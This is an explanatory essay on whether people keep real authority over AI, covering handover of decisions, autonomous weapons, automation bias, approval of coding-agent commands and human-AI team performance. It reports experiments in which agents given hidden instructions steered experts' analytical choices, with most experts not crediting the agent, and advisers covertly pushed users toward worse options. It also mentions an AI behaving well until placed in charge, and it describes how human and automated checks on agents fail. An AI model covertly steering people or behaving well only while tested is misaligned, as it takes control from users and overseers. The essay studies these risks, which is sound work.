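A defender of handover can answer that AI may become better at choosing goals too. It might notice that the hospital's waiting list penalises people who were diagnosed late because they were poor, and persuade the doctors that their own principles rule this out. But the hospital can take that advice without giving the AI authority. The AI needs authority only if its view should prevail when people have heard its reasons and still disagree. It is much harder to establish that the AI is right in those cases, because there is no measure comparable to a crash rate. In Alexander's favoured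 version of handover, as Teslo quotes it, people first determine "to our own satisfaction" that a godlike AI is fully aligned. Nearly everything in the proposal depends on this step, and Teslo doubts that anyone could complete it.

Amodei's boundary has a weakness, because long tasks include choices about goals. An AI that handles the whole design of a cancer drug has to decide how much nausea is worth an extra month of life. People can decide such trade-offs in advance, but only the ones they think of. Longer tasks will leave more of them to the AI by default, so a society could give up much of its authority without ever voting to do so.

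### Whether a handover can be reversed

If delegating a task to AI turns out to be a mistake, people can correct it as long as they can take the task back. After a serious accident in October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company, and the cars left the streets. Cities still had human drivers, police could enforce the order, and Cruise had to obey it.

Ball explains why people might not so easily regain authority over a whole society. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who could all withhold their cooperation. If machines do the fighting and administration, and data centres produce the revenue, people lose that leverage even if elections continue, and they would have nothing to bargain with if they wanted their authority back.

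A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a country is considering giving an AI authority over its economy for the next 50 years. There is a 95% chance that the AI governs well, which is one unit a year better than human government, and a 5% chance that it governs badly, which is ten units a year worse. The country could also wait five years while it tests the system, then refuse it if it fails. The test never rejects a good system.

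| Choice | Expected gain over 50 years |
|---|---|
| Hand over now, and take authority back after five years if it goes badly | 45 |
| Wait five years, with a test that catches every bad system | 42.75 |
| Hand over now, permanently | 22.5 |
| Wait five years, with a test that catches one bad system in ten, then hand over permanently | 22.5 |
| Wait five years and learn nothing, then hand over permanently | 20.25 |

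Making the transfer permanent halves its expected value, although it is still very likely to turn out well. Waiting is worthwhile if the test catches more than a tenth of the bad systems. An AI that behaved well until it was in charge could defeat such a test, and then the delay would bring losses and no benefit. For someone who expects AI to cure diseases, the units lost in those five years represent deaths from those diseases.

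The answer also depends on how bad a bad outcome would be. If it meant losing only one unit a year, handing over permanently right away would be worth 45, which is more than waiting would be worth even with a perfect test. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the worst case is a disappointing government or the end of human self-government, which driving data can't settle.

### Who decides what counts as better

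Even for driving, the size of AI's advantage depends on which crashes people count. The independent study found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes overall than human drivers. The company claims 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer serious crashes, the latter reported in Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). These differences do little harm because all three measures favour AI. When measures conflict, choosing one in effect decides the outcome. For example, a hospital administrator who judges the kidney program by years of life added has already chosen it over the waiting list.

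Amodei says democracies should decide. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, asks whether any public would vote to build a technology designed to replace its labour, and objects that companies invite people to comment on how AI should behave but never on whether to build it. In a September interview that Lovely quotes, Amodei said he was open to oversight or joint governance by a group of democratic governments, but that this would be "the work of years". Lovely notes that Amodei also thinks extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027. If AI does arrive that soon and joint governance does take years, the companies will have made the main decisions before the institutions exist.

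Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would give the question to a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the labs and national governments. An assembly would have a much better claim to speak for the public than a chief executive does. But its members would still depend on experts to tell them what the systems can do, and many of those experts work at the labs. Its advisers could therefore have much of the real authority even though the assembly formally decides. The assembly could reduce this problem by choosing its own experts and hearing from ones who disagree with each other.

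### The hard case of autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons challenge every part of this argument. In a conversation with Mounk, Ball defined them as weapons that can identify, track and kill human targets with no human intervention. In June 2024, Anthropic signed a contract with the US Department of Defense that restricted the use of Claude for such weapons and for mass domestic surveillance. According to Dispatches' opinion piece *AI and Its Discontents*, the Trump administration designated Anthropic a threat to the national security supply chain on 27 February 2026 and banned it from government contracts because it would not permit those two uses. That same month, Amodei said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons.

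The argument from driving applies here too. Suppose such a weapon hit half as many civilians per attack as human soldiers do, because it never panicked or took revenge. More civilians would then die if a human had to make the decision. Requiring a human decision might also lose the war if the other side's weapons reacted faster, and a country that loses a war to a dictatorship loses its self-government. Amodei makes roughly this point, and it means that people who care about self-government can either support or oppose requiring a human decision.

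But strikes differ from driving in several ways. Armies dispute who counts as a civilian, and the army that fires usually does the counting, whereas people agree on what a crash is. A lower error rate can also come with more total harm. If mistakes fell from ten in every 100 strikes to five, but cheaper weapons led a commander to order three times as many strikes, the number of mistakes would rise by half. Waymo's total crashes in Los Angeles also rose while its crash rate fell, because its cars drove more miles, but those extra miles took people where they wanted to go.

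Whether to obey an order to fire on a crowd is the clearest case of a decision that people should keep even if AI makes it better. The best reason is that soldiers' ability to refuse helps protect everyone else. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers who had been ordered to fire on crowds mutinied instead, and the Tsar abdicated within days. An army of machines that always obeyed would remove that check, and the better the machines performed, the more completely they would remove it.

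The case for a human decision does not rule out every autonomous weapon. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles must fire within seconds, kills nobody if it works as intended, and is of little use against a crowd. The case is stronger when the targets are people, and strongest when they are a government's own citizens. Lawyers and diplomats have tried to write such limits into rules on meaningful human control.

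## Does the person who approves really decide?

Rules about AI often assume that a person who has to approve a machine's proposals controls the machine. Horn (2026), in *„Ein Prinzip, das beruhigt“*, found that nearly all large German media companies require a "human in the loop" when they use AI, but hardly any have written down what this person has to do. Similarly, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that when experts work with AI agents, the agent writes the code and offers advice while the expert makes the decisions that matter.

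### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine doesn't flag. It leads to errors of commission, such as a physician approving the wrong cream because the app recommended it, and errors of omission, such as a physician overlooking a suspicious mole in the photographs because the app flagged only acne.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students carry out a simulated flying task, some with instruments alone and some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who faced the same events without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though reliable instruments in front of them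 contradicted it.

Skill does not reliably protect people from a machine's influence. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer help. The six most skilled readers were worse at detecting difficult cancers with that help. Six people is a very small sample, but the result is what one would expect if good readers search less thoroughly once a machine has marked the suspicious areas.

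People can also trust a machine too little. DIW Berlin's *KI-Diagnose überzeugt Hausärzt\*innen weniger als ein gleichwertiger Schnelltest* (2026) reports an experiment in which 372 Danish general practitioners estimated a patient's risk of a urinary tract infection. An AI diagnosis swayed them less than a rapid test of equal quality. Automation bias is therefore common but depends on the setting, and nobody can assume that a particular approver has it.

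### A trial decided by coin flips

In those studies, the machine could be wrong. But much expert work involves choices with more than one defensible answer, where an approver can follow the machine without making a mistake. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin), which Anthropic published in October 2026, reports a randomised trial that tested who makes these choices.

Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what an intervention changed, were recruited for a study. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, analysing data from a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advice service for its members. They had to estimate how much the service helped and recommend whether to extend it to all farms or close it. According to the Chinese technology site IT Home (2026), the cooperative's board wanted a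 productivity gain of about 3 to 4%. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the five decisions each analyst faced.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences between farms | Compare how farms changed over time |
| Which farms to assess | All members | Only farms that enrolled |
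| How to weight farms | By how much they produce | Equally |
| What to recommend | Close the service | Extend it |

These choices can determine the answer. Suppose the advice raises a farm's yield per hectare by 5% and its costs by 3%. The 5% gain is enough for the board, but yield per dollar of cost rises by only about 1.9%, which is too little. A cooperative that wanted more food would use yield per hectare, and one that wanted more profitable farms would use yield per dollar.

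For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way. Because the coin flip was unrelated to the merits of the farming options, if analysts sided with the agent more than half the time, the agent must have influenced them.

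On the four analytical decisions, analysts sided with the agent 86% of the time, so the coin flip changed the probability of choosing a given option by 72 percentage points. Analysts who had already taken a position switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. IT Home adds that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence.

Many analysts probably had no view of their own for the agent to change. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that in 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent made the case for one option and seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other.

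Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Those who had always followed the agent were as confident as the others. A manager reading the justifications would have had little chance of telling which choices the analyst had made independently.

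The analysts may have been aware of the agent's influence even though they left it out of their explanations. Someone asked why they chose a method will tend to talk about the method, and they may repeat an argument because it convinced them. Herdağdelen and colleagues accept that participants may have been persuaded or may have just gone along. In either case, the agent had much of the real authority, even though the analyst had the formal authority.

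The agent had a much weaker direct effect on the final recommendation. Its preference changed the probability of a given recommendation by 17 percentage points, which could be chance (p = 0.069). People may be less willing to let an agent influence a conclusion than the steps that lead to it. But in an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four earlier decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An analyst could therefore ignore the agent's advice about the service and still reach the conclusion that its earlier advice had made likely.

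The agent also seems to have made the work better. IT Home reports that 55% of analyses by people without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent, and that the median times were 90 and 65 minutes. All 50 participants had the agent, so this comparison wasn't randomized, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the gap is large, and anyone who wants analysts to work alone so that they keep control should expect more mistakes.

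### How far the result extends

The most important limit is that the agent had instructions to persuade. An ordinary agent might present both options more often or give way sooner, but it would still favor some options over others. When the researchers ran the agent without instructions, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Random choices would produce any particular set of five in about 3% of runs.

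In the trial, the coin flips pushed different analysts in different directions, but an agent with a consistent preference would push them all the same way. If two analysts each follow it 86% of the time, and are otherwise independent, they will agree on about 76% of choices, compared with 50% if each chose at random. Their manager might take this agreement as confirmation, even though it mostly results from their using the same agent.

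Consistency may also protect an analysis from its user's politics. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) tested two coding agents on data that many research teams had used to estimate whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Prior beliefs about the question account for much of the variation between human teams. When the prompt stated an anti-immigration belief, the agents' average estimates barely changed, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. But if everyone in a field used such an agent, the field would lose the spread of results that shows how much depends on the analyst's choices.

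The trial also had only one task, which used synthetic data. Its 50 participants knew the statistics but were new to farming, and almost a third had two years' experience or less in analysis. The researchers registered their plan after the first 17 participants had started, which could have let them choose tests that suited the early results. This could hardly account for the 72-point effect, but it is a reason to be more cautious about the smaller effects.

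Evidence from everyday use seems to point the other way, but it may understate the agent's influence. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a model read transcripts of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attributed each decision to the user or the agent. It credited users with about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, and 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. The analysts' choices of method would count as planning. However, a transcript shows who stated a decision more clearly than it shows who shaped it. If an analyst types "compare the changes over time" after the agent has argued for that, a reader could easily credit the analyst.

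### Why asking for more approvals can weaken each one

The analysts in the trial made a few large choices. People who use coding agents also have to make many small ones, such as whether to let the agent run a command or edit a file.

Many users stop approving each action individually as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, so part of the rise may come from people changing a setting they never wanted.

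Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, as the rate rose from 5% to about 9%. They appear to have switched from approving each step to watching for problems. This can be a sensible use of attention, but the agent no longer waits if the user looks away.

People who still approve each action may not be checking it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests. That rate might be appropriate, since most commands are harmless. To find out, the company had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

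Suppose one command in 500 is dangerous and reading a command properly takes 15 seconds. Someone who reads them all will spend more than two hours reading for each dangerous command. Each harmless command gives them another reason to expect the next one to be harmless. A company that adds approvals to be safe may therefore get less scrutiny of the few dangerous commands and a record that makes the approver look responsible.

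Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most approvals with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers tended to miss the same commands as the check, and caught only six of the 116 dangerous ones it let through. Adding a tired human reviewer to the check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic has a stake in this comparison, and the testers had no code of their own to lose. A developer might look harder at a command that could delete a year of work. Anthropic also found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of sessions with the automated check. But both figures cover only sessions that its safety system had already flagged, and the people who chose each mode may have been doing different work. The developer Simon Willison accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour,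 but notes that the automated check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

### When deferring is reasonable

One can defend the analysts who followed the agent. People routinely defer to accountants and surveyors. If an agent makes few coding errors, someone new to farming who works with it has some reason to expect its advice about measuring yields to be good too. The analysts didn't know that a coin flip had determined the advice, and following it was not a mistake, because both options were defensible.

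This is a good defence of the analysts' decision to listen to the agent, but it doesn't show that they were in control, because the agent still settled most of the analysis. How much this matters depends on the kind of choice. If a question has a right answer and the agent finds it more often than the analyst, deferring to the agent will reduce errors. But whether to measure yield by land or by cost depends on what the cooperative wants, so someone should have asked its board. The choice between the two kidney patients likewise depended on the hospital's aims.

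Deference is also risky when an adviser has aims the user can't see. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues gave 233 people an AI adviser for everyday decisions such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a friend. Some of the advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that these advisers shifted preferences towards worse options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. At least three-quarters of participants still called them helpful, so people's sense that advice helped them is weak evidence that it did.

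Planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend for monitoring reviewers, can help distinguish reasonable deference from automatic approval. An approver who accepts sound recommendations but rejects ones with mistakes they could reasonably detect is using judgment, even if they agree with the agent 95% of the time. If they accept sound and flawed recommendations equally often, their approval adds nothing.

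Planted errors don't work for choices without a right answer. For those choices, the approver should be able to give the best case for the other option and say what would make them choose it. If an agent argues for yield per hectare, an analyst who can explain that yield per dollar would suit a cooperative short of money has at least considered the choice, while one who can only repeat the agent's argument may not have noticed that there was a choice.

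Checking an agent's work this closely reduces output. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same agent on a data-science test that a large US company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work. As a result, they finished less, so an employer who counted completed tasks would have preferred the people who checked less.

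### Remedies and their costs

Warning people is easy but doesn't seem to work well. Requarth describes an experiment in which people wrote essays on contentious issues with biased autocomplete suggestions. Their attitudes moved towards the suggestions, and neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards prevented this. Knowing more about AI may not help either. In another study, which used law school admission questions, people who knew more about AI were more confident in their performance but judged it less accurately.

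Better evidence supports asking people for their own decision before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Barbara Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and other designs that made people think before relying on an AI, in a study with 199 participants. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than adding explanations did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so a company that chose software by user satisfaction would tend to reject them.

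People who commit to an answer may also reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Having people answer first can therefore make them more independent without making them more accurate.

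Taking a position first may offer only modest protection against an agent that argues back. In the coin-flip trial, analysts who had already taken a side still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. Those analysts chose when to take a position, so the figure doesn't measure what would happen if everyone had to take one. Still, it suggests that someone who quickly notes a first impression won't always hold to it through an hour of work with a persuasive agent.

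Herdağdelen and colleagues propose that agents should point out when a choice arises and give the best argument for each option. Nobody has tested this in their setting. Analysts would have more to read, and the agent would still decide which choices to point out. A related approach is to have the agent explain the work instead of doing it. In a trial with 52 developers, Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) found that AI help lowered their understanding of the code except when they used it for explanations. Using the agent this way leaves people better able to check the work, but it saves much less labour.

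For small, frequent actions, the best remedy is probably to ask for approval less often. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual requests for approval. Part of the difference must come from plans being more open to disagreement, so the figures don't prove that users read plans more carefully. Still, a person can judge one plan against their own goals, which they can't do with a hundred separate commands. Software can check the commands, as long as someone accepts responsibility for the dangerous ones it misses.

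An organisation can't make a slow, independent judgment on every choice, so it has to pick the choices that need one and allow time for them. In the cooperative's case, the choice of measure would justify an hour's discussion with the board, unlike the spelling of a variable name.

### What would settle the question

A better trial would use ordinary agents with no instructions to persuade. Researchers could randomly assign experts one of two models that usually favor different options, and measure how much the experts' choices depend on which model they got. The experts should work in their own field, on decisions that have consequences for them, for several months, since trust and fatigue take time to build. The trial would need about 260 people, roughly five times as many as the first one, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 17-point effect on the final recommendation at 5% significance.

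The experiment should also vary the order of work. Some experts would see the agent's recommendation first, some would commit to a view first, and some would get the best case for each option. A few of the recommendations should contain errors that a careful expert could find. If experts caught most of these errors and their choices depended little on which model advised them, human approval would be a real check. If they caught the errors but still adopted their model's preferences, approval would protect the quality of the work, but the agent would choose its direction. If they adopted the preferences and also missed the errors, approval would protect neither the quality of the work nor human control over its direction.

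## Do people and AI together do better than either alone?

An approver who studies every case and makes their own decision can still make the results worse. Suppose an agent decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. The approver catches 30% of the errors, which removes 15, but also wrongly overrides 2% of the 950 correct answers, which adds 19. The total is now 54 errors, four more than the agent made alone.

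Mixed teams can combine the machine's speed with the person's judgment, which is why people often defend them. But even when both are capable, someone has to recognise, case by case, whether the person or the machine is right.

### When an approver helps

Let e be the agent's error rate, c the share of its errors that the approver corrects, and f the share of its correct answers that the approver wrongly overrides. The approver reduces the number of errors only if

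c × e > f × (1 − e)

An agent with a 5% error rate gives 19 correct answers for every wrong one. To improve on the agent's accuracy, an approver must therefore be more than 19 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. The approver above is only 15 times as likely. The table shows how this requirement changes with the agent's error rate, for an approver who wrongly overrides 2% of correct answers.

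| Agent's error rate | Share of errors the approver must correct to break even |
|---|---|
| 20% | 8% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 38% |
| 2% | 98% |
| 1% | Impossible |

As agents improve, an approver has to wrongly override fewer of their decisions to avoid doing more harm than good. People may override a good agent less often, which would help. But if an agent is wrong 1% of the time and the approver catches 30% of its errors, wrongful overrides have to stay below about 0.3% of all decisions.

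The formula counts all errors equally, which is often unreasonable. In the first example, the approver is worth having if the errors they remove are on average at least 27% more harmful than the ones they add. A physician who occasionally catches a dangerous prescription and sometimes replaces one adequate cream with another easily meets that standard.

### The average team

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On the outcomes measured, the teams did better on average than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

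The average effect of working as a team was negative for decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27), and positive for tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image (+0.19). The positive average was based on only 34 results and could have been due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the team beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did better, the team did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one set of experiments that used the same design for several tasks, people classified 81% of bird pictures correctly, the AI 73%, and the team 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right, the AI 73%, and the team 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also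 good at judging when to trust the AI's answer. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they studied, so people could overrule the AI even on tasks where it was more accurate.

Comparing teams with whichever party scored higher alone is slightly unfair to the teams, because luck probably raised that party's score. The systems were also old, and most were not generative AI. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the analysis found no overall gain or loss when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023, so the losses might have been disappearing.

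These losses persist in the newer evidence. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). The update covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from just 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. Without the outlying experiments, the shortfall shrinks to 0.20.

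The update includes only peer-reviewed work, so it too lags behind current models. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which may mean that the 0.53 is too high. Results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor predictor of how any particular team will do. Still, the two analyses share almost no studies, and both found that people usually do better with AI than alone, but often no better than the AI would do by itself.

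### How experts waste good predictions

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) hired 180 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays, and varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. Seeing the clinical history improved the radiologists' accuracy on average, but seeing the AI's predictions didn't, even though the AI was more accurate than almost two-thirds of them.

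The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, so they weren't ignoring it. They became more accurate when it was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of what they had seen themselves, although both came from the same X-ray.

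The second mistake can do a lot of damage. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain disease. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 30%. The AI, reacting to the same shadow, also says 30%. This adds no new evidence, so the estimate should stay at 30%. But someone who treats the two opinions as separate evidence would raise it to about 62%, and might treat a patient who is probably healthy. Giving the AI too little weight would make the increase smaller, but the estimate shouldn't rise at all.

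Agarwal and colleagues then worked out that, because radiologists make these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. Radiologists also took longer with the AI's help, which is another reason to divide the cases. Learning to defer divides cases in much the same way, but in this study the reason is that people are bad at combining the AI's prediction with their own information. One weakness of the study is that its "right" answers came from a panel of five specialists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test.

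*Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (Krass, 2025) describes an experiment in which fact-checkers with AI help did worse than the AI alone on the statements it was most confident about. Moehring, who worked on both this study and the one with radiologists, told Krass that the fact-checkers mainly overrated their own information, whereas the radiologists underrated the AI's.

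Both studies used classification software, but people can also fail to make good use of a language model. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

### Dividing the reading of mammograms

In a Swedish trial called MASAI, AI took over part of the work of breast screening. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish screening. In the trial's AI group, software scored each woman's risk and used the score to assign her scan to one radiologist or two. It also marked suspicious areas for them.

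*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for nearly 106,000 women randomly assigned to AI-supported or standard reading.

| Measure | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that screening caught (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

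Radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, about what one would expect if nearly nine in ten scans went to a single reader. Sánchez reports that screening also found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, but notes that the trial didn't measure deaths or overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm). Some of the additional cancers could be overdiagnoses.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the results as 12% fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings. That difference could easily be chance, since the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial does establish that the rate did not rise by 20% or more, the limit the researchers set in advance. The evidence that sensitivity improved is stronger than the evidence for fewer cancers between screenings.

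The contrast with the chest X-rays gives some support to dividing work rather than sharing it, but the comparison isn't clean. In MASAI, the software both sorted the scans and advised the radiologists, so we can't tell which helped. No group of women had their scans read by AI alone, so the trial shows that radiologists with AI did better than pairs of radiologists, but not whether they did better than AI alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* adds that the evidence of higher detection comes from one randomised trial, in one country, with one AI system.

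### Adviser, coach or delegate

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, February 2026) reports a negotiation experiment that kept the AI the same and changed only its role. In groups of three, 243 people played a game in which they traded coloured chips. The chips were worth different amounts to different players, so a good trade left both sides better off, but nobody knew the others' values. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of AI help, and chose at every turn whether to use it.

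Each group's score was its gains from trade divided by the most it could have gained. In an earlier study without AI, groups averaged 0.537.

| Role of the AI | What it did | Players who preferred it | Change in group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Recommended a move, which the player could change | 44% | +0.006 |
| Coach | Commented on the move the player had drafted | 15% | +0.026 |
| Delegate | Made the move itself, with no veto | 19% | +0.084 |

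The remaining 21% preferred no AI. So the most popular role brought almost no benefit, and the only sizeable gain came from the delegate, which fewer than one player in five wanted. Groups with the delegate scored about 0.62, compared with 0.60 for simulated groups of only AI agents, so the mixed groups may have matched or beaten both people alone and AI alone. But the gain from the delegate was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons (p = 0.10).

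Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to a "human filter". The delegate's offers went out unchanged, but players with an adviser ignored its offers or made them more cautious, and only 30.5% of those with a coach changed their offer after hearing its comments.

This explanation doesn't fit the trades very well. Accepted offers that used the AI created nearly the same value with the adviser (3.20) as with the delegate (3.29), and there were about as many of them. Most of the difference came from offers players wrote themselves, which created 2.68 in adviser games and 3.11 in delegate games. Players may have learned from the delegate's bolder offers, but the adviser produced plenty of good offers too. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that skilled negotiators may have been more likely to play by themselves when the alternative was a delegate they couldn't overrule.

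The delegate doesn't seem to have exploited anyone. Players who made all their own offers in delegate games earned about 22% more than players in the earlier study, and slightly more than those who used the delegate. This could also be chance. The players didn't know when they were dealing with an AI, and might have been warier if they had. The AI also took more than ten seconds of a 60-second turn to respond, which left people with an adviser or coach less time to think.

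### What predicts a gain

Dividing a task between a person and an AI seems to work better than having both make the same decision. The 2026 meta-analysis found better results where people and AI did different parts of the work, and the Swedish trial is consistent with this. The evidence is still limited. Only three of the 106 experiments in the earlier analysis fixed the division of work in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could have been due to chance. In the 2026 meta-analysis, the experiments that divided the work may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

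A person also adds more when they have information the AI lacks. The clinical history helped the radiologists because it wasn't in the X-ray, while a second opinion on the same image mostly repeated the first. Moehring suggests training AI to focus on what people often miss, even if that makes it less accurate on its own.

Being able to question the AI may also help. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed the answers of 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone got 55.5% right and GPT-4o alone got 71%, but people who could talk to GPT-4o did better than either. They improved even on questions the AI couldn't solve by itself. In a second dataset, 1,621 people received AI advice with explanations but couldn't reply to it. They did worse than people working alone on every question the AI got wrong. The two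 datasets involved different tasks and AI systems, so conversation may not explain the whole difference. Conversation also has risks. In the coin-flip trial, an agent argued analysts into its own choices.

How well someone does a task alone only partly predicts how well they will do it with an AI. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that solo performance could not predict at least 38% of the variation in how well people worked with AI. People who were better at inferring what information the AI had benefited more from working with it. A company's best analyst may therefore not be the best person to approve an AI's work.

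Feedback probably matters too, though these studies provide less evidence on it. Moehring thinks radiologists have learned from long experience how far to trust their own judgment, but have had no such practice with an AI's predictions. If so, approvers should improve when they find out how their overrides turned out. In some jobs they can find out within minutes, but in breast screening a missed cancer may not be discovered for two years, and by then the software has probably changed.

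### Better results with less control

All these scores measure how good the outcome was, not whether people could understand, steer or stop the system. A division of roles can improve the outcome while making those things harder. In the trading game, for example, the delegate produced the highest scores, but its users couldn't veto any offers.

Players tended to propose small, even swaps, which lowered their scores. Zhu and colleagues point out that such offers can signal fairness and build trust, which people may value more than a few extra chips. A player who wanted an even trade and got one was in control, even if the trade lowered the player's score. We can't conclude that people's overrides are mistakes without knowing that they were pursuing what the score measures.

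Cost can favour replacing people with AI even when keeping them improves the results. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* modelled several arrangements for breast screening in the UK. Two radiologists plus AI gave the greatest health benefit, about two extra hours of healthy life per woman over her lifetime, but cost £73 more per woman than current screening. Replacing both radiologists with AI gave about 47 extra minutes and saved £160 per woman, which made it the best value for money by the usual British standard.

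That calculation leaves out much of how radiologists help keep the software under human control. Google's mammography software ran at 12 British sites without affecting patients' care. The data there differed enough from the earlier test data that the developers had to reset the software's threshold for flagging a scan. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* concludes that such systems need continuous monitoring. A programme with no human readers would need another way to notice such problems, such as tracking how many women the software recalls and having radiologists read a random sample of scans.

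Monitoring like this can preserve control without case-by-case approval, which can be a bad way to preserve it. An approver who adds four errors per 1,000 cases might be worth keeping if they would also notice that the agent had started to go wrong. Otherwise, the office gets worse results without gaining any control.

### A fairer test

Most experiments can't show whether a team beats both of its members, because they never test the AI alone. A better experiment would randomly assign the same kinds of cases to a person, an AI, a person who approves the AI's answers, and a team that divides the work in advance. It should use current models and experienced staff, run for months, and weigh errors by the harm they do. Half of the approvers could get regular feedback on their overrides.

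Organisations can do part of this themselves by saving the agent's answer before anyone changes it, then comparing both that answer and the final one with what turns out to be true. However, distinguishing an error rate of 54 per 1,000 from one of 50 per 1,000 takes about 17,000 cases (at 5% significance and 80% power), so many offices could have an approver who makes results worse for years without finding out.

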